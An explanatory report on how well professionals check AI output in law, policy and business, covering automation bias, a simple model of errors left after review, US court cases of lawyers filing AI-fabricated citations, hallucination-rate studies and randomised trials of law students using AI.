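# How Far Professionals Check AI Work in Law, Policy and Business Strategy

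## What counts as human validation and how it is measured

Human validation is a person's check of the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before that output takes effect. For example, a solicitor reads an AI-drafted letter before signing it, a civil servant reviews a machine-sorted list of public comments, or a manager decides whether to adopt a price that a program recommends. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text in response to a written request. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, and it sometimes contains hallucinations, which are invented content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist.

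Professions and regulators commonly respond to this risk by making a person answerable for the result. That person is a validator, whose task is to check an AI's output and approve, correct or reject it before it takes effect. It is hard to establish whether a validator who signed off actually checked the output, because the signature is the same whether or not they read it attentively.

Rubber-stamping is formal approval without a check that could have led to a different result. Identifying it requires knowing whether the validator would have had a real chance of noticing and changing a wrong draft. A single approval of a correct draft can't show this.

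### What a validator needs

A validator needs evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different result from the AI's. A reader who has only the draft can judge only whether it sounds right. For a legal memo, the evidence is the judgments it cites, and for a policy briefing, it is the underlying data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the AI first fetches documents and bases its answer on them, gives the validator sources to check. Somebody still has to read them, because a linked page may not support the sentence that cites it.

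Good review procedures tend to fail when reviewers lack time. Someone with 120 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough. *Human review*, an audit checklist from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions.

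Reviewers vary in competence. A trainee can confirm that a cited judgment exists, but deciding whether it supports the argument takes someone who knows that area of law. Reviewers' authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A junior associate may have that power over a draft but not use it when a partner has promised the draft to a client by five o'clock.

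Philosophers and lawyers have tried to state the requirements more strictly. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority falls under causal power, and evidence and competence fall under epistemic access. The last condition adds that the overseer must be willing to make the effort, which an employer cannot grant in the way it grants access to a system.

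UK law makes a similar distinction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision about a person counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its recruitment guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator, the ICO, asks whether a human with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision can really influence it before it applies. One case study describes a manager who sees a red, amber or green score for every job candidate, along with the candidate's full answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions. Because the same manager can validate some decisions and rubber-stamp others, validation has to be measured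 for each decision, not inferred from a description of the process.

### Deference, automation bias and reliance

Deference means acting on an AI's output instead of one's own judgment, whether or not that is justified. An accountant who enters a program's depreciation figure without recalculating it is deferring, usually with good reason.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system failed to flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. For example, a paralegal changes a correct filing deadline in the diary to match a wrong date from an AI tool, even though the court rules are open on the desk. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a lawyer reviewing a lease reads only the clauses that the software has highlighted and misses an uncapped indemnity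 on page 30. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no wrong statement for anyone to accept or reject.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as when an analyst copies a market-size estimate given in the wrong currency. Under-reliance is rejecting an AI's output when it is right, as when an official strikes out a correct statutory reference because it differs from the repealed one they remember. Both terms describe outcomes, so applying them requires knowing whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same definitions and describes the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

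Bias and over-reliance often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A validator who checks a translation carefully but misses a mistake because they lack the vocabulary has over-relied without being careless. Weak checking can also occur without an error. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that a person who settles for a correct but mediocre answer has not strictly over-relied, though they may not have thought critically. This matters in strategy and policy, where many outputs vary in quality but few are simply false.

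Anchoring happens when a first figure, answer or draft pulls later judgment towards it. For example, a claims manager who would have offered £50,000 to settle a dispute first asks an AI what it is worth. The AI's answer is £80,000, which the manager thinks is too high, so the manager offers £70,000. The manager rejected the AI's figure but was still influenced by it. In a log of accepted and rejected recommendations, this would count as independent judgment.

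### From control rooms to chatbots

Concern about people who supervise machines long predates language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Lee and colleagues summarise her argument, mechanising routine work and leaving the exceptions to a human takes away the routine practice the human needs to handle those exceptions. In process control, for example, an operator in an automated plant might watch steady readings for weeks before having to take over.

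Much of the later evidence came from aviation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined research on complacency, where operators monitor an automated system poorly, with research on automation bias, which studied people who take advice from a decision aid. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They traced both problems largely to attention and reported them among experts as well as novices. This suggests that inattention is less a personal failing than a predictable result of how an employer arranges the work.

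The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that automation bias also occurs with newer systems, including in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an AI-assisted labelling task and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. It also cites a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted both the text and the writer's own opinions towards the views the chatbot suggested.

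The analogy with aviation has limits. A pilot monitors a small set of instruments whose failures engineers have catalogued, whereas a validator reads prose in which the error could be anywhere and the surrounding sentences make it more convincing. The AI Act nevertheless adopts the older concept of automation bias by name, and Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems fair, because knowing about the bias does not give validators more than four minutes per draft.

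### Errors left after review

A little arithmetic shows what review has to achieve. Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and let f be the false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Errors survive review in two ways. The reviewer misses a share e(1−d) of all outputs, and spoils a share (1−e)f that had been right. The share of outputs still wrong after review is therefore

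e(1−d) + (1−e)f

on the assumption that the reviewer properly repairs every error caught and that every false override creates a new one.

If e = 5%, d = 40% and f = 2%, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong. The reviewer catches 20 of those and misses 30, then wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct drafts. The review therefore reduces the number of errors from 50 to 49, and takes about 167 hours at ten minutes a draft.

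The approval rate doesn't show this. The reviewer approves 961 drafts (96.1%), of which 931 are correct and 30 contain missed errors. A perfect reviewer would approve 95%, but so would someone who rejected 50 drafts at random, which would leave the work worse than the AI had made it.

| Reviewer of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong | Detection rate | False override rate | Approval rate | Errors left |
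|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| The reviewer in the example | 40% | 2% | 96.1% | 49 |
| Rejects 50 drafts at random (average result) | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |

A high correction rate does not prove diligence either. The reviewer in the example changes 39 drafts, 19 of which were already right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says more generally that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading such rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend and qualitative reviews of individual cases.

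Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than f/(d+f), which for this reviewer is about 4.8%. The reviewer cuts 200 errors to 136 when the AI errs in 20% of drafts, but raises 10 errors to about 26 when it errs in 1%. A reviewer who was useful with last year's model can therefore do harm with a more accurate one this year, without working any differently. Findings about d and f may last longer than findings about how often an AI errs, which go out of date with each new model. However, a better model probably makes subtler mistakes, which could lower d.

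The count gives every error equal weight, which no profession does. If the 20 errors the reviewer caught were invented court cases and the 19 the reviewer introduced were misplaced dates in a chronology, the review was well worth the hours. An office can weight the errors caught and the errors introduced by the harm each type does, which changes the break-even point.

Estimating d requires knowing about errors the reviewer missed, so somebody has to plant known errors in the workflow or have a second expert reread a sample that includes approved drafts. That sample has to be fairly large. In the example, only about three in every hundred approved drafts are wrong, so an audit of 20 could easily find none.

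### What each kind of evidence can show

The most vivid evidence comes from incidents, such as a court finding fabricated citations in a brief. Such a finding establishes that a false statement got past everyone who should have stopped it, and the court's inquiry often reveals how. But incidents don't show how often checking fails, because nobody counts the briefs that were fine or reports the fabrications that a careful associate deleted before filing. The list of cases can therefore grow whether detection rates are falling, steady or rising. Incidents also over-represent mistakes that outsiders can easily prove, such as citing a nonexistent case, compared with subtler ones, such as a lopsided summary of a real case.

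Surveys cover the ordinary work that never leads to an incident, but they rely on what people say about themselves. One of the most detailed is by Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They recruited 319 people through the online platform Prolific, all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 usable examples of real tasks. Nearly all the participants (309) used ChatGPT; the results list AI tools by product but not by model version. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically, explained why or why not, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

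Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher. Forty-four participants mentioned lack of time as an obstacle, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they did not know the subject. Eleven regarded checking as outside their job, including one who wrote marketing copy and left the checking to another part of the team.

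The 59% measures self-reported critical thinking, which is broader than checking. Participants counted activities such as writing a better prompt and adjusting the tone of the result, neither of which tests whether the content is true. They had read examples of critical thinking at work before answering. These were meant to make the question clear to everyone, but they may also have prompted some to answer yes. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's answer.

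More fundamentally, the survey did not test whether the AI's outputs were correct. It therefore cannot distinguish workers who over-rely on AI for tasks it does badly from those who leave its work unchecked on tasks it does reliably, which may be sensible. The researchers also stress that the link between confidence and critical thinking is a correlation. Microsoft Research has since said the survey suggests that people review low-stakes output less critically and high-stakes output more thoroughly. This finding rests on people's descriptions of their own habits and does not show how many errors they catch when the stakes are high.

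Administrative records, such as approval logs, timestamps and edit histories, come from real work and can cover all of it. They can reveal some rubber-stamping, as when someone approves a 40-page report nine seconds after opening it. They are much weaker evidence of good review. A reviewer who took a long time may have been reading carefully or doing something else, and, as Lee and colleagues observe, someone who reuses an AI's text unedited may have thought hard before deciding not to change it.

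Records are more useful when an outsider compares them with what the organisation believes about itself. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also ran its own inquiry into recruitment, which involved over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers thought that their hiring managers made the decisions with the software's support, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone. The inquiry covered a different group, so it does not refute the survey, but it is a reason to discount answers from organisations that have never tested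 the procedure they describe.

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can therefore calculate d and f directly. Random assignment then shows whether a change in the task, such as a warning or a tighter deadline, alters them. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them revise. This sequence lets researchers identify participants who relied well on the AI, by switching from a wrong answer to its correct one, and those who relied well on their own judgment, by keeping a correct answer against wrong advice. A simple rate of agreement with the AI doesn't distinguish participants who switched to its answer from those who would have given that answer anyway.

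The method is an imperfect match for professional review. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used the answer-first sequence in at least some of their tests, while a validator normally sees the AI's draft before forming a view, when anchoring should be strongest. Committing to an answer first may itself make people more careful. Twenty of the studies relied on novices and about seven on simulated AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure but only eight did so for under-reliance, and counting only the errors people accept does not show whether their checking did more good than harm. A participant who meets an error in every third case also has much more reason to stay alert than a validator who meets one in a hundred.

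Field trials randomly assign professionals to do real or realistic work tasks with or without AI. They offer the best evidence on whether people produce better work with AI than without it. That comparison alone does not show how well anyone checked the AI's work, because a group with a very good model will score highly even if its members paste in whatever it writes. To measure the effect of checking, researchers also need to score the AI's unreviewed output on the same tasks. If professionals with AI do no better than the AI alone, their review added no measurable improvement, and if they do worse, it lowered the quality. Graders can score the unreviewed drafts afterwards, provided that someone has kept them, so no unreviewed work has to go to a client.

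## Lawyers who filed fabricated citations

Court filings have left a large public record of AI errors that professionals missed. A brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, cites earlier decisions by name, volume and page, so an opponent or a judge can look each one up. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations, because under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have a basis in law. That lawyer is also better equipped than most people who check AI work, with the training to read a judgment, the authority to rewrite the draft and, usually, a subscription to a database of real cases.

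In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case, lawyers for a client with an injury claim against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT to research a reply to its motion to dismiss. They said that their subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the client's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

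The copies failed as evidence because they came from the program whose output was in doubt. A check needs a source that the AI did not write. Even the standard sources were unreliable for a few days after Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. According to *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian's account from the University of North Carolina Law Library, the research services Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases, before replacing it with an image.

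The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). By then, Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent law firms on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in the citations and told the firm. Sullivan & Cromwell cannot have been ignorant of the risk, because it advises OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on deploying AI safely (Above the Law, 2026).

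Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April and wrote to the judge that Saturday. In the letter, filed in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), he admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations, apologised and took responsibility. He did not name the AI tool, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

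The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and tracked whether they had. In the training, it told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also required them to check every answer and citation independently, and the firm treated failure to do so as a breach of policy. Dietderich said nobody had followed the AI policy when preparing this motion.

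The firm's separate procedure for reviewing all legal citations also failed, missing the AI's inaccurate citations and other errors that Dietderich attributed wholly or partly to manual mistakes. He did not say who did the review, how long it took or whether the reviewer opened the cited cases, so an outsider can't tell whether it was a formality or a real check that caught few errors. An emergency motion presumably left little time, though he did not offer that as an excuse.

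Dietderich attached a schedule of corrections with 42 entries, some of which fix several mistakes. Of these, 21 concern the motion, and the firm said that they included both AI errors and manual ones but did not identify which were which. The other 21 concern related filings, such as the petition and two witnesses' declarations, and the firm did not believe that AI had caused any of those errors.

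The corrected text does little to show which errors came from AI and which were manual. In the motion, the firm replaced wording attributed to earlier decisions, changed many page numbers and corrected the capitalization in one quotation. It changed the volume, page and year for one bankruptcy decision. In a witness's declaration, it corrected the subtitles of reports by the UN human rights office and Amnesty International, which either a tired associate or a language model could have gotten wrong. The manual errors also show that the firm's citation review had a weakness that a rule about AI tools would not have fixed.

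### A case with fabrications on both sides

Opposing counsel caught the fabricated citations in the Prince case, but neither side caught the other's in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi decided on 8 June 2026. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock read three of the parties' filings and could not find six of the cited cases, four from the city's lawyers and two from Withers's. All four lawyers learned of the fabrications from the judge's order to explain them.

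Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer who co-signed them as local counsel. Kathleen Wilson, who wrote Withers's filings, drafted them with an AI program called First Drafts and checked none of the authorities they cited. She told the court she had not known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two documents citing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

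Kathryn Williams, who wrote for the city, was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. Most of the professional courses she took in 2025 covered AI. Her research software was built for the places where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and the judge found that she knew this when she used it. Her case and Sullivan & Cromwell's show that having a rule does not guarantee that lawyers follow it. They are not evidence that such rules are useless, because firms whose rules work have no fabricated citations to explain to a judge.

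The two local lawyers had not used AI or known that their colleagues had. Mark McClinton had let Williams put his signature on earlier filings that he had not read, and she also put it on these, which he had not seen. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of Wilson's drafts with her but did not check the citations. The judge said the case illustrated the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

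She removed all four lawyers from the case, fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each, and barred the two drafters from her court's cases for two years. She had already cancelled the March trial. The clients had to find new lawyers or, in Withers's case, continue alone.

Judges have also begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ethics blogger Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that courts have admonished lawyers over the past year for failing to spot and report an opponent's fake citations. This gives opposing lawyers, who have a strong motive to find mistakes, a duty to act as a second check.

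### Real cases, invented quotations

A lawyer using AI can also misstate the law while citing only genuine cases. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a brief by Steven Howe, whom the trial court had appointed to represent a defendant at public expense. The defendant was appealing against the longer sentence he had received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking.

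Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to produce a first draft. He then worked in the same file for six hours. The brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious, and they then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. Howe had also told them that the court in an earlier case, *Washington*, reversed a sentence increase like his client's, but that court had upheld the increase. He misdescribed one other case, *Anthony*. The court there ruled for the defendant on an unrelated point about how to count participants, and that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

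Six hours on a timesheet would have looked like a careful review. Howe probably improved the draft in some respects, but he did not compare its central claims with the cases. Reading *Washington* would have shown him that the decision went against his client. Searching for the case names would not have revealed the error, because the cases were real.

Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and he admitted the errors promptly. The court denied him payment for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

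### What the American Bar Association asks

The main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because the ABA does not license lawyers, but courts cite it, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*. It applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and supervise the people who work for them. Those who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI. The ABA has stressed that lawyers must verify citations and factual assertions before they file them in court (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

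For other work, the committee did not require lawyers to recheck everything, and thought the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. It gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all after checking the tool's summaries against a smaller sample of the contracts and finding them accurate. The committee also thought that a tool designed for legal work might need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gave a reasonable basis for relying on it.

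A commentary in the National Law Review objects to giving weight to past experience because vendors keep changing their models, so a tool's reliability last week may not predict its reliability today. The committee also described generative AI as a rapidly moving target. The objection is strong against a general feeling that a tool has worked well so far, but weaker against the contract example, where the lawyer measures the error rate on documents of the same kind. That lawyer would need to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

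The case for checking legal products less also looks weaker after 2026. Howe used a product from one of the best-known legal publishers, and Williams used software built for legal research. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Some courts now give lawyers less discretion. The UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

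### Counting the cases

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), which sells US legal data, reported 2,184 for 10 October, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 for 23 November.

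Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted in the October data, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 decisions worldwide involve licensed lawyers. The US lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in the part of 2026 that Vaquill could count.

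Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations by an opponent, but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track all fake citations. Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the rest include warnings and orders to explain.

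Like any list of incidents, the database cannot give an error rate. For a fabricated citation to appear there, a judge or an opponent has to notice it, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. Let N be the number of AI-assisted filings, p the share that contain a fabrication, and c the share of those that end up in the database. The number of entries is then

K = N × p × c

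and only K is known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that US lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings in the period covered by the 361 entries for 2026, and that half of the fabrications reached the database. About 0.07% of the filings would then have contained one. With 100,000 filings and a 5% chance of reaching the database, the share would be about 7%, a hundred times higher. The database is consistent with both.

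Surveys of AI use count people, so they don't show how many filings were prepared with AI. They do suggest that the number has grown, which alone would add entries to the database. Hicks cites a 2026 survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Unrepresented litigants make up a larger share of the database than lawyers, but this does not show that lawyers check more carefully, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

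Even the number of known cases is uncertain. According to the UNC Law Library, at the start of June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797.

The trend has also become less clear. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit cited the database in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating". But Robert's figures for the year show a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

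Some of the fall is probably due to a delay in collecting decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only about 712 near the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older decisions later. He will probably find more from recent quarters too. A real decline would still fit his explanation, but the same pattern could appear if judges have tired of writing about fake citations.

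### How often the tools err

Tests of the tools can provide an error rate, which court decisions can't, but each result applies only to the models tested. The figure lawyers and judges quote most comes from Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The products used RAG, which their makers had promoted as a cure for invented citations, but still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the figure covers much more than fake cases. The makers have since changed the products, so the figure is no longer a reliable estimate of how often the current versions hallucinate.

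A newer study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, which many unrepresented litigants are likely to use. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier model.

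That rate is per citation, so it is not comparable with the 17–33% per answer. If errors were independent, a 6.57% rate would give a brief with ten citations about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Errors probably cluster in difficult requests, which would lower the chance for a typical brief. The result also doesn't cover paid tools that search a legal database first, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

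Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the checking. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI tools, added examples from an existing dataset, and planted errors of five types. An agent based on GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web before deciding, caught 82.8% of the errors.

| Planted error | What a checker needs | Detection rate of the GPT-5 agent |
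|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The text, read with understanding | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | An edition with official page numbers | 18.2% |

The agent also found more than ten typing errors that the briefs' writers had missed years earlier. It did poorly on page numbers because it lacked access to the official pagination, which free databases often omit. Before relying on such a checker, courts would also need to know how often it flags genuine citations, since a clerk would have to spend time on each one. Still, a lawyer who files a nonexistent case in 2026 has missed an error that software can almost always catch.

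The remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a later court had overturned. A citator, which tracks whether cases have been overturned, can find those decisions, but only a lawyer who knows the client's position is likely to notice a needless concession.

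### What a fake citation reveals

A citation to a nonexistent case is almost certain proof that the person responsible for the filing did not open that case. Few other professional mistakes show so clearly that someone skipped a check, which helps explain why judges treat this one so severely. A fabricated citation is much weaker evidence about the rest of the lawyer's work.

Williams argued in Mississippi that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Aycock considered this irrelevant to the violation and quoted another court, which had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck". This makes sense as a rule for courts, because a judge and an opponent still waste hours looking for the case, and a lighter penalty would encourage confident lawyers to skip the check. But the rule does not settle how much judgment the lawyer exercised. An experienced lawyer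 may know a rule well, decide that it helps the client and ask an AI only for a case to cite, yet file the same fake citation as a lawyer who pastes in an argument without understanding it. Ridgeway had at least discussed the substance of the drafts she signed, while McClinton had not seen his, and the fabrications in the two sides' filings looked alike.

A brief without fake citations is equally hard to interpret. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise it and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Brinsa also reports that the lawyer chaired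 the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

A search for invented quotations would have found none in the corrected brief. If automatic checkers become routine, fake cases could almost vanish from court filings without lawyers giving any more thought to the arguments they sign. To find out whether lawyers are giving them more thought, someone competent would have to compare the AI's draft with the filed version and judge the changes. Courts rarely see the draft, and in *Farris* the first sign that one existed was an unchanged file name.

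## Trials of law students drafting and revising with AI

Court records seldom show how lawyers used AI to write what they filed, but experiments let researchers control how AI is used. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, ran three trials with several groups of co-authors. They gave law students the kind of work junior lawyers do, decided at random who could use AI for it, and graded the results. The students used GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal research product Vincent AI in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest.

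### Faster work and similar grades with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first trial, in which 59 Minnesota students each completed four tasks in the summer of 2023, two with GPT-4 and two without. They drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook about breaks for expressing breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product containing an allergen needed a warning label. One of the researchers graded each task without knowing who had used GPT-4.

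On a four-point scale, grades with GPT-4 were 0.17 higher for the complaint, 0.24 higher for the contract, 0.07 higher for the handbook and 0.07 lower for the memo. Even the largest gain was smaller than the gap between a B+ and an A−, which is about 0.33. Students reported spending 24% less time on the complaint, 32% less on the contract, 21% less on the handbook and 12% less on the memo. Where GPT-4 helped most, it helped weaker students more than stronger ones. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with law exams. GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on the student's starting skill.

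The students had watched about two hours of training videos, which told them to assess each assignment themselves before asking GPT-4. But the researchers also paid them a flat fee and, because the imaginary client wanted a low bill, told them to stop once they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervisor. They therefore had good reason to finish early rather than spend the saved time on checking. A law firm that rewards quick turnaround gives its associates the same incentive.

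Before learning their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had improved their work most. This judgment is useful because a lawyer who knows where a tool is weak can focus their checking there.

### Vincent AI and o1-preview on six assignments

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) report the second trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a journal article that first appeared as a working paper in 2025. In October 2024, 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each did two assignments with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two with neither. Vincent AI, made by vLex, uses RAG to base its answers on legal sources. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Blind graders scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World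 Value of AI*).

Each tool improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| Assignment | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Memo to a partner | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate cases | Better | Better |
| Email to a client | Better | No clear gain |
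| Letter about a non-compete clause | No clear gain | Better |
| Nondisclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reported that the gains in the working paper were about 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Students also finished five of the six assignments faster. Their writing was clearer and their work better organised with both tools, and their legal analysis was deeper on three assignments with o1-preview.

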